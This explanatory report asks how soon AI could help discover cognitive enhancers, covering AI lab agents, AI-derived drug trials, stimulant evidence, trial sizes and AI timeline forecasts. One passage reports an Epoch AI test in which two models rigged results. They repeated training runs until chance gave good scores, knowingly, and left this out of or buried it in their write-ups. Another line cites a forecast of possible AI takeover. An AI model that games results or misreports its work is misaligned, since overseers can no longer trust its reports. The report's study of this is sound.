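AI agents that do routine laboratory work might help sooner. In February 2026 Anthropic announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), whose Janelia Research Campus developed widely used sensors that light up when a neuron fires. Anthropic and HHMI plan to build agents that bring together knowledge about experiments and connect it to laboratory instruments (Anthropic, 2026). *Partnering with Anthropic to supercharge research and help cure disease* (Kim, 2026) lists four jobs for the agents at the Allen Institute: describing and cataloguing brain data, finding patterns across different types of data, designing DNA, and classifying brain cells.

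When they announced the Allen agreement, both partners said they aimed to reduce months of work to hours, but neither gave a measurement. Anthropic has since released Claude Science, which puts literature, data, code and computing power in one place. According to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic unveils Claude Science for scientific research* (2026), it includes more than 60 scientific databases and lets users trace a result back to the code that produced it. Rosetrees' *New Claude Science AI Could Help Accelerate Your Research* (2026) lists the Allen Institute among its early users. A convincing measurement would compare how long similar projects took with and without the agents, including the time people spent checking the agents' work.

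Even if the agents achieve their goal, the overall time saved could be modest. If a study takes nine months of experiments and three months of analysis, cutting the analysis to a few hours would shorten the study from twelve months to about nine. Laboratories might save more time by choosing better experiments. Jonah Cool, who leads Anthropic's life sciences partnerships, gave the example of a scientist who wants to run 100 experiments but has the resources for only 10. He said in *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (Goldman, 2026) that AI was starting to help choose between existing hypotheses and moving towards helping to form new ones.

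Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up assumes that ideas are scarcer than resources. But Andy Hickl, the Allen Institute's chief technology officer, told Kim that the difficulty isn't coming up with good ideas but "having the capacity to explore them". AI can supply some of that capacity by analysing more data, but the institute would still need people and equipment to test more hypotheses in living tissue. Hickl's remark comes from a press release and concerns one unusually well-funded institute, so it is weak evidence about biology as a whole. Still, it suggests that a laboratory with plenty of ideas would gain less from AI than Amodei expects.

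### When the task is to invent something

AI research is a good place to test whether AI can make discoveries, because it requires no laboratory animals or chemicals. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an early attempt at such a test, which the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. Epoch AI asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. It compared their results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI system had seen the paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

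Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement, after Epoch allowed for how much Sol's technique slowed down training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

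The same behaviour would be harmful in a search for enhancers. If an agent tests 20 useless compounds on mice, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to work by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look promising. In the cloning experiment, too, many of GPT-5's best reactions did less well when scientists tested them again. Repeating a cloning reaction takes a day or two, so the mistake could be found quickly. A false result about memory might go unnoticed until a human trial years later.

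*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors graded the results. In both, the agents did all the engineering without help but fell short at open-ended research.

One reply is that newer models do better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score on Epoch's task, but it had probably seen the human paper in training and rebuilt part of its method. Its score is therefore better evidence that it can carry out a known idea than that it can invent one. Fable 5.1, which also seemed to know the paper, tried to reproduce the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye still describe progress as exceptionally fast, and think recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues drew the same conclusion about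 speed in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), based on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They added that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure.

Epoch's result is therefore good evidence about two models on one task, but a poor guide to what AI will be able to do in 2028. Better models would remove some of the obstacles to finding an enhancer, such as weak ideas and careless analysis. They would also need to report failures honestly, or people would lose much of the time saved to checking the work.

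### Has AI found a target for better thinking?

None of these experiments has produced a validated target for improving cognition in healthy people. BrainBench tested predictions, OpenAI's experiments improved laboratory methods, and the brain maps describe anatomy. Robin suggested a possible target, but for an eye disease. Earlier research identified the targets of existing stimulants without AI, and those drugs give healthy people modest gains at best.

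Robin's success would also be hard to repeat for reasoning, because a disease offers much better ways to check an idea before a human trial:

| Step | Macular degeneration | Healthy reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a process to change | Eye cells clear away too little debris | Nobody knows which process limits a healthy adult |
| Test a drug in cells | Measure how much debris the cells take up | Measure a stand-in, such as the strength of connections between neurons |
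| Test it in animals | Look for damage to the retina | Test learning in mice, a poor guide to human reasoning |
| Test it in people | Measure eyesight | Measure reasoning, then find out whether work improves too |

In an afternoon, an AI system could propose a thousand drug targets for improving reasoning, but laboratories have no quick test to show which are worth pursuing. A stronger connection between neurons in a dish might mean better memory in a person, no change, or a higher risk of seizures.

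At this stage, AI might help most by providing a better test of whether a drug improves reasoning. If it found a pattern of brain activity that changed within minutes of taking a drug and reliably predicted better reasoning, researchers could screen existing drugs in healthy volunteers far more quickly. An AI system could then learn from each round of results, much as GPT-5 did with the cloning reactions. Until such a test exists, developers who want quick results would do better to start with drugs already known to affect human thinking, because trials in people have at least shown that acting on those drugs' targets can affect cognition.

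## Clinical trials of AI-derived drugs and of existing enhancers

A cognitive enhancer discovered by AI would still have to work in people, and no trial of one is publicly known. The closest evidence comes from drugs that AI helped to find for diseases and from stimulants that some healthy people already take. Human trials of the AI-derived drugs give some idea of which steps AI speeds up and how often its drugs succeed. The stimulants' effects are the baseline that a new enhancer would have to beat.

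### Success rates in Phase I and Phase II

An AI-derived drug is one for which AI did most of the work of finding the target, the molecule or a new use. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) was the first count of how such drugs fare. It found that 80–90% succeeded in Phase I, well above the industry average, but about 40% in Phase II, roughly the average.

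The percentages come from very few drugs. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 75 compounds had entered trials since 2015. Of these, 21 of the 24 with Phase I results succeeded, as did four of the ten with Phase II results. By a standard calculation, the true success rate could be from 68% to 97% in Phase I and from 12% to 74% in Phase II. AI-derived drugs might therefore do much worse or much better than other drugs in Phase II.

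Jayatunga and colleagues conclude from the high success rate in Phase I that AI is good at designing or finding molecules with the properties a drug needs. But their count included existing drugs for which AI had found a new use, and drugs that have already been through human safety tests are more likely to pass Phase I. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports another explanation from Bender and colleagues, that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. If that explains the high success rate, the rate would not carry over to an enhancer with an untried target.

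A real advantage in Phase I would still be valuable. If 87.5% of drugs passed Phase I and 40% of those passed Phase II, 35 out of every 100 would get through both, compared with 20 if only half passed Phase I. But the Phase II results do not yet show that AI chooses better targets.

The newest count is larger but adds little evidence about whether the drugs work. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports an analysis, presented at a cancer conference, of 117 "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies. By December 2025, 60 had completed Phase I and only eight had completed Phase II. A drug can complete a phase without succeeding in it, so these figures can't be used to update the success rates. The count also depends heavily on which drugs are included. One tracker listed about two dozen AI-designed drugs in clinical development in late 2023, while Jayatunga and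 colleagues found 67 still in trials that year.

*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) also warns that the Phase I advantage might not last in later trials. That matters because better success rates around Phase II would help drug development most, according to David Shaywitz, a co-author of a recent paper on AI in drug research, in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). He and his colleagues reached this finding by modelling equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at each stage. Much AI work instead goes into finding molecules, because researchers have plenty of labelled data for that step. Shaywitz compares this to searching for lost keys under a streetlight.

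### Rentosertib, from target to Phase III

Rentosertib is the best example of a drug for which AI did most of the early work. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. AI proposed both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule that blocks it. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that, according to one of the lead investigators, nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis.

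*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the developer, Insilico Medicine, took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for the last round of tests before human trials. The usual time is three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, so AI may have saved one and a half to three and a half years. Insilico says in *AI Meets IPF* that its projects now take 13 months on average to reach this point.

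These comparisons come mostly from the company and may leave out some of the work. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes an earlier AI-designed compound whose widely quoted timeline excluded the time spent developing the model. Excluding that time is reasonable when estimating how long the next drug will take, but it exaggerates how quickly researchers produced the first one.

After a Phase I trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico tested rentosertib in 71 patients in China for 12 weeks, comparing three dosing schedules with a placebo. It mainly checked safety but also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 on placebo. A rise of about 80 millilitres is large enough to matter to patients.

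The result is promising but imprecise, because each group had only about 18 patients. IntuitionLabs gives the margin of error for the rise at the highest dose as 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres, so the true benefit could be very small. Seven patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems, although four of them were also taking nintedanib, another lung drug. Only 67% of the highest-dose group completed treatment, compared with 88% on placebo. Few healthy people would risk liver damage for a better memory, though patients with a fatal disease might accept these risks.

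The Phase III trial began in September 2026. About 320 patients will receive either rentosertib or placebo for a year, and the main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. The investigator quoted by AIAIAI.FYI hopes for approval three to four years after the trial began, or about 2030. AI sped up the discovery of rentosertib but has not noticeably sped up its trials. Insilico gave the drug to the first volunteer at the end of 2021, so approval in 2030 would mean more than eight years of human testing and review, about as long as for a typical drug.

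Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, expects AI to reduce some later delays too. In The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*, he divides a drug's development time into delays in getting information, delays in running the work, and time that biology requires. He thinks AI could sharply cut the first two, which make up about 40% of the total. Removing them completely would shorten a 12-year project to 7.2 years, so his forecast of seven to eight years depends on AI removing almost all of this delay. Nobody has yet shown that AI brought a drug to patients that quickly.

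### Has any AI-derived drug won approval?

By mid-November 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected date of the decision.

Approval looks likely because the drug worked well. In two large trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. In a direct comparison, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, compared with 14% for an older drug that acts on the same target.

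Zasocitinib may not count as AI-derived, though. Its inventor, Nimbus Therapeutics, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and the target was already known. Nimbus's head of research says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". The drug is good evidence that computers can help chemists make a better molecule for a known target, but much weaker evidence that AI can find a new way to affect the brain.

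If the definition includes new uses for existing drugs, AI-derived drugs have already won approval. In early 2020 BenevolentAI used AI to search the medical literature for COVID treatments and identified the arthritis drug baricitinib. The FDA allowed emergency use that November and fully approved the drug for some hospitalized COVID patients in May 2022. In April 2022 it approved Igalmi, a film that dissolves in the mouth, for agitation in people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Its maker, BioXcel Therapeutics, credits AI with finding this use for an old sedative, although doctors already knew that the sedative calmed people.

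Baricitinib is an encouraging precedent for an AI-derived enhancer because people had already taken the drug for years when researchers began testing it against COVID-19. But the pandemic also made those trials urgent and provided patients for them. If AI identified an existing drug as an overlooked enhancer, researchers would again start with a drug that people had already taken, but without the same urgency or supply of patients.

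### AI-derived drugs for the brain

Ulotaront, an experimental drug for schizophrenia, is the most instructive example for enhancement. Its developers gave compounds to mice without first choosing a target, then used machine learning to compare the animals' recorded behaviour with that of mice on known psychiatric drugs. This method could also be useful for enhancement, where researchers have many chemicals to test but don't know which target to choose.

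In a four-week Phase II trial of 245 patients, which Koblan and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020, symptom scores fell by 17.2 points on ulotaront and 9.7 on placebo. But in July 2023 its developers, Sumitomo Pharma and Otsuka, announced that it had failed in two Phase III trials with about 900 patients in total. In one trial the placebo group improved by 19.3 points, about twice as much as in Phase II, and neither dose of ulotaront did meaningfully better.

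The companies thought the large placebo response might have hidden a real benefit. It may have, but the Phase II result may also have been partly luck. AI let the developers find a candidate without first choosing a target, but it could not show whether the drug would help patients more than a placebo.

Using the same method to find an enhancer would have another problem. Software can recognise a mouse that behaves as if it had taken a known antipsychotic or stimulant. But no known drug makes healthy people reason much better, so the software would have no example to match and would be more likely to find another stimulant.

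DSP-1181 failed much earlier. It was meant to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder by acting on a known target for serotonin, one of the brain's signalling chemicals. The British company Exscientia used AI to design the molecule for the Japanese drug maker Sumitomo. They completed the early research in under 12 months, compared with the usual time of about four and a half years. In January 2020, DSP-1181 became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials.

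Two years later, Sumitomo dropped the drug after Phase I because it had not met the trial's criteria. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes the drug's safety profile as favourable and notes that companies also drop drugs for business reasons. Designing it took about three and a half years less than usual, but patients did not benefit.

Verge Genomics also used AI to propose a drug target for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a brain disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The company's drug, VRG50635, failed an early trial. Its researchers expected a blood marker of nerve damage to fall, but it rose.

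Recursion Pharmaceuticals had a more ambiguous result with REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain. In a Phase II trial, the malformations shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and in 28% on placebo. Recursion stopped developing the drug in May 2025, which *AI in Drug Discovery* attributes partly to limited evidence that the drug worked.

| Drug | Condition | What AI contributed | Where it stopped |
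|---|---|---|---|
| Ulotaront | Schizophrenia | Finding a compound from mouse behaviour | Phase III: no better than placebo |
| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Faster design of a molecule | After Phase I |
| VRG50635 | ALS | Finding a target | Early trial: blood marker got worse |
| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Finding a possible treatment | After Phase II |

Four failures are too few to show that AI does worse with the brain than with other organs, especially as most brain drugs fail anyway. The failed drugs also came from older systems. Today's models can reason about a drug's mechanism in ways that the software behind DSP-1181 could not, though good evidence is still lacking about which changes in the brain help people.

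No AI-derived drug is known to be in trials for improving cognition in healthy people. None of the 12 leading programmes that IntuitionLabs listed in July 2026 is for a brain drug, and most are for cancer. Insilico has programmes for the nervous system, but they are for diseases. A small trial could have gone unnoticed because registries do not record whether AI helped to find a drug. At the usual pace of development, an enhancer approved by the early 2030s would have to be in trials already or enter them very soon.

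### The AI companies' own programmes

Anthropic began developing drugs in 2026, but not enhancers. It said it would work on neglected diseases that other companies consider unprofitable and concentrate on the stages before human trials. Its first programmes are for muscular dystrophy, a group of diseases that weaken the muscles. According to *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* (Dogum, 2026), they came from Mithril Medicine, a one-person company whose purchase by Anthropic became public in October.

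Anthropic's stated reason for choosing a project is that a disease is neglected. A cognitive enhancer would not meet it, because a safe pill that improved healthy people's thinking would have an enormous market. The company would be more likely to contribute by selling AI to others. The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup* reports that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences group, wants "a meaningful percentage" of the world's work in the field to run on Claude. The startup, Coefficient Bio, had built software to plan drug research, find candidates and manage dealings with regulators. Anthropic could therefore help another company develop an enhancer without choosing that goal itself.

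Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's company, works mainly on cancer and immune diseases. It raised $5 billion in November 2026, partly to move its drugs towards human trials, and reported good results from laboratory and animal tests. Hassabis first expected human trials by the end of 2025 and later by the end of 2026, but in July the company had not yet named a drug for testing in people.

Neither company has announced a programme to enhance cognition in healthy people. Faster drug discovery helps only the projects that someone starts, so if companies use AI mostly for cancer and immune disease, those fields could advance rapidly while enhancement hardly changes. The companies could change course quickly, however, because a model that designs cancer drugs can also help to design brain drugs.

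### How well existing enhancers work

The most useful summary of existing drugs is *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, by Roberts and colleagues (2020). It combines 47 studies in which adults who had slept normally took modafinil, methylphenidate or dextroamphetamine, and compares their test scores with scores on placebo.

| Drug | Average effect on all tests | Clearest improvements |
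|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 0.12 SD | Updating information held in memory: 0.28 SD |
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 SD | Recall: 0.43 SD; sustained attention: 0.42 SD; inhibitory control: 0.27 SD |
| Dextroamphetamine | No significant effect | None |

If these drugs raised general ability by the same amounts, modafinil would add about two IQ points and methylphenidate about three. These estimates are probably too high, because the studies mostly tested narrower skills. Methylphenidate has a larger effect on recall. It would move an average person to about the 67th percentile on a test of remembering words or pictures, although that wouldn't necessarily make them better at choosing between two policies.

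Other analyses found similar results. Kredlow and colleagues (2019) estimated modafinil's overall effect at 0.10 SD. Ilieva, Hook and Farah (2015) found that amphetamine and methylphenidate slightly improved self-control and short-term memory, and improved memory over longer periods more. They also found signs that researchers had published positive results more readily than negative ones, and concluded that the true benefit was probably modest.

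The results for dextroamphetamine do not rule out an effect. Roberts and colleagues had only ten studies of it, and a benefit for some people can disappear in an average if the drug makes others worse. The studies also mostly tested single doses, so they provide little evidence about people who take a stimulant every working day, who might learn to use it better, become used to it or sleep badly.

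People are poor judges of whether these drugs help them. Ilieva and colleagues (2013) gave 46 healthy adults amphetamine and a placebo on different occasions. The drug produced no clear overall improvement on a range of tests, but participants thought they had done better when taking it. If the FDA relied on users' opinions, as it has for some cosmetic products, it could approve an enhancer that raises users' confidence more than it improves their thinking.

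Takeda has recently launched another kind of alertness drug, oveporexton, for narcolepsy. It mimics orexin, a wakefulness signal that many people with narcolepsy lack. Healthy people already make orexin, so the drug may do much less for them when they are rested. It could still help them when they are short of sleep, which is when modafinil's benefits are clearest.

### When the problem is harder

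Most tests in these studies ask people to remember a list, watch for a signal or hold back a response, but few jobs consist of such tasks. *Not so smart?* (Bowman et al., 2023) used a harder task, the knapsack problem. Participants saw items, each with a weight and a value, and had to choose the most valuable combination within a weight limit.

No simple rule always gives the best answer. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, and the choices are one item that weighs 6 kilograms and is worth $60, and two items that each weigh 5 kilograms and are worth $45. Taking the item with the highest value per kilogram leaves no room for either of the others, so the total is $60. Taking the other two gives the best total, $90. With more items, people have to search through many combinations and decide when to abandon an approach.

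Bowman and colleagues gave each of 40 healthy people methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo on different days. On the drugs, participants spent more time on the problems and tried more moves, but their moves were less productive and the combinations they chose were worth less on average. They found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly reduce that rate. The researchers concluded that the drugs increased effort but lowered its quality, and made participants search more randomly.

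The people who were most productive on placebo tended to lose the most on the drugs. Some of this drop would happen without any drug, because people who score unusually well one day usually score closer to average on another. But that would only bring the best performers down towards the average. Many of them fell below it, while weaker performers rose above it, so the drugs probably harmed some strong performers.

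Results were somewhat more favorable in a study of chess players. Franke and colleagues (2017) had 39 players compete against a computer after taking modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or placebo. On modafinil and methylphenidate, players thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time. Their scores across all games did not improve, but when the researchers excluded games lost on time, players scored better on both drugs.

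Both experiments found that stimulants made people work longer on hard problems. The extra time seems to have helped in chess, when players had enough time, but not in the knapsack task. Together, the studies tested fewer than 80 people, and neither used problems that people had worked on for years. They are still a good reason not to assume that a drug that improves attention will improve judgement. For example, an adviser who took a stimulant might read more documents before a meeting but give worse advice.

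A new drug could avoid this problem if it improved the quality of thinking directly. Giving existing drugs only to the people they help might also increase the average benefit, since an average gain of 0.2 SD could include large gains for some people and losses for others. But researchers would have to test each person several times to distinguish a real benefit from normal day-to-day variation.

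### Why small effects need large trials

Small benefits also make new enhancers slow to find, because people's scores differ far more from one another than the drug changes them. If a trial has *n* people in each group, chance alone typically makes the groups' average scores differ by about √(2/*n*) SDs. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times that size, which is where the rule of 16 divided by the square of the effect size comes from:

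people per group ≈ 2 × (2.8 ÷ effect size)²

A trial of a drug about as effective as methylphenidate (0.2 SD) therefore needs roughly 400 people per group. For an effect of 0.8 SD, the formula gives 25 people per group, and a more exact calculation for small groups gives 26.

Small trials can also be misleading when they succeed. With 20 people per group, an effect has to reach about 0.64 SD to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2 SD, every significant positive result from such a trial will be at least three times the true effect. An AI system trained on a literature full of these results would overestimate the effects of the drugs it proposed.

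Researchers can use fewer participants by giving each person both drug and placebo on different days, as Bowman and colleagues did. This removes much of the variation between people. If a person's scores on different days have a correlation of 0.7, a trial needs about 120 people in total to detect an effect of 0.2 SD, instead of 800. The design works best for a drug that wears off within a day, and is much less suitable for a treatment that slowly changes the brain. Another drawback is that people improve at a test just by taking it again.

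The problem gets worse when AI has to learn by trial and error. In OpenAI's cloning experiment, GPT-5 could compare 8 to 10 variations in each round because every reaction gave a clear result. Comparing ten potential enhancers with one placebo group would take about 4,400 people per round if each drug had an effect of 0.2 SD, or 286 if each effect were 0.8 SD. Showing that a new drug beat methylphenidate by 0.1 SD would take about 1,600 people in each group. AI could design the ten drugs in days, but researchers would have to recruit and test all those people before the AI could learn which drug to improve.

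## Forecast dates and a worked timeline

Trials this large take years, so a new enhancer could easily arrive after the decisions it was meant to improve. That depends on when people can start taking it and when governments, companies and voters make the main choices of the AI transition. Forecasters disagree by about twenty years over when very capable AI will arrive, and most do not consider drugs.

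### When forecasters expect very capable AI

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly when an AI company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone closer to Amodei's powerful AI.

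Their main evidence is a METR report on Anthropic, described in the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a combined set of tests. It also guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, progress with AI's help would be about 1.7 times as fast as without it.

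This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. At 1.1, AI would be adding only about 8% to the speed of progress, and much of the case for 2027 would disappear. Lifland and colleagues also used several other methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. But most relied on similar data, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to.

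Other forecasters have also moved to earlier dates. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel now expects superhuman AI in about 2028 instead of 2031. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei, expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard way of training AI on human feedback, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The same post has a section on the many sceptics.

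A large panel of experts gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

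These medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they leave out the 20% chance that it does not. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives about a 20% chance by 2039, and the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

In August, Anthropic asked its staff and US adults a narrower question, whether AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff and 39% of the adults expect that it will. The Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. Finding out what limits healthy reasoning might well be a discovery of that kind, so these figures are directly relevant to how soon the search for an enhancer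 could succeed.

| Who | When asked or published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
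| US adults | August 2026 | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% expect it by 2030 |
| Panel of experts | April–May 2026 | AGI in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if before 2100 |

### Why the dates are so far apart

The forecast dates differ partly because they refer to different milestones. An AI company could replace its researchers years before anyone sold a system that outperformed good lawyers, accountants and teachers at an affordable price. Society could also change a great deal before then. The same panel gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did. That is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039, although the two figures combine the experts' answers in different ways. The panel's members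 therefore probably expect the AI transition to be under way before the panel's date for AGI.

The panel also answered about six months before METR's report appeared. In between, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics. Some members would probably give earlier dates now.

The forecasters also differ in what they see and whom they work with. Anthropic's staff use the company's newest models every day, but people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to take a job there, and staff may gain financially if it does. Members of the AI Futures Project study fast AI progress full time. They try to model how AI speeds up its own development, and a forecaster who gives this feedback little weight will forecast a much later date. Forecasts vary widely even within the expert panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*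 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest.

Recent history favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, though the expert panel had given AI only a 10% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take 6 to 18 months.

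But the AI Futures Project's own dates have been unstable. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that replaces human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident, but they abandoned those dates within three months.

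The panel's dates are probably too late, but a single report on one company is a weak basis for planning around 2027. It is safer to work out what would happen under several dates.

### Forecasts about AI-derived drugs

The same panel has made one forecast about medicine. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts what share of US sales of recently approved drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs or products derived from them. Their median answers were 1.6% for 2027, 5% for 2030 and 25% for 2040. For 2040, superforecasters gave a median of 45% and the public gave 15%.

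Forecasters who expected low shares pointed out that approval takes years and that AI-derived drugs had done no better than others in Phase II. Those who expected high shares thought AI would become a standard tool by 2040, or that one or two extremely successful drugs could dominate sales. Some also said it was hard to define an AI-discovered drug.

The panel predicted that AI's progress in mathematics would come later than it did, but this is only a weak reason to bring its drug forecast forward. A computer can check a proof in hours, whereas a drug needs trials. Todd notes that most forecasters underestimated what AI could do but were right to expect little effect on economic output or employment so far. Drug sales, like economic output, depend on institutions and physical work.

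AI's share of drug sales is also a poor guide to when an enhancer will arrive. AI could discover most new cancer drugs without anyone looking for a drug to improve reasoning in healthy people, or it could produce one excellent enhancer while its overall share stayed small. Crowd forecasts can be even narrower. Good Judgment Open (2026), a public forecasting site, asked whether four AI drug companies would file to start human trials, and the question closed after less than four months. Amodei's and Kurzweil's dates are more relevant to enhancement, but neither man gave probabilities for them. A calculation from stated assumptions is more useful because readers can change the assumptions they disagree with.

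### A timeline from a 2027 start

The date at which people can use an enhancer is:

date of use = start date + discovery + trials + uptake

The enhancer arrives in time if this date falls before people make the decisive choices. Suppose a well-funded project starts in January 2027, AI helps it find a drug and finish the first animal tests in one year, and the people who most need the drug start taking it six months after the trials end.

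These are all assumptions, and most are generous. Discovery and animal tests usually take four to seven years. Even with AI, Insilico Medicine takes just over a year to choose a molecule. Half a year might be enough for a few thousand officials and researchers to start taking a drug, but not for most of an electorate.

The length of the trials is the most uncertain part. One year is about what Amodei thinks possible for a very effective drug. Four years would be much faster than usual, although elexacaftor, the cystic fibrosis drug, took less than three. The longest case, 7.5 years, matches the average for 2014–18 in OpenAI's paper.

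The calculation also needs a date for the decisive choices. The start of 2030 fits forecasts like those of Sentinel and the AI Futures Project, if people settle the main questions within two or three years of superhuman AI. The start of 2048 fits the expert panel's forecast, and the start of 2035 lies between them. The table also includes a project delayed three years, to January 2030, perhaps because companies work on cancer first or because AI is not yet good enough at biology.

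| Project starts | Trials | Date of use | Choices by start of 2030 | Choices by start of 2035 | Choices by start of 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 year | Mid-2029 | 6 months early | 5.5 years early | 18.5 years early |
| 2027 | 4 years | Mid-2032 | 2.5 years late | 2.5 years early | 15.5 years early |
| 2027 | 7.5 years | Start of 2036 | 6 years late | 1 year late | 12 years early |
| 2030 | 1 year | Mid-2032 | 2.5 years late | 2.5 years early | 15.5 years early |
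| 2030 | 4 years | Mid-2035 | 5.5 years late | 6 months late | 12.5 years early |
| 2030 | 7.5 years | Start of 2039 | 9 years late | 4 years late | 9 years early |

If people make the decisive choices by 2030, a new enhancer will be ready in time only if the project starts at once and its trials take one year, and then with only six months to spare. The calculation leaves no separate time for the FDA's review, which usually takes about ten months, so an ordinary review would make the drug late. If Christiano is right about a possible takeover within 6 to 12 months, the danger comes before the project has found its molecule, and people would have only the enhancers that already exist.

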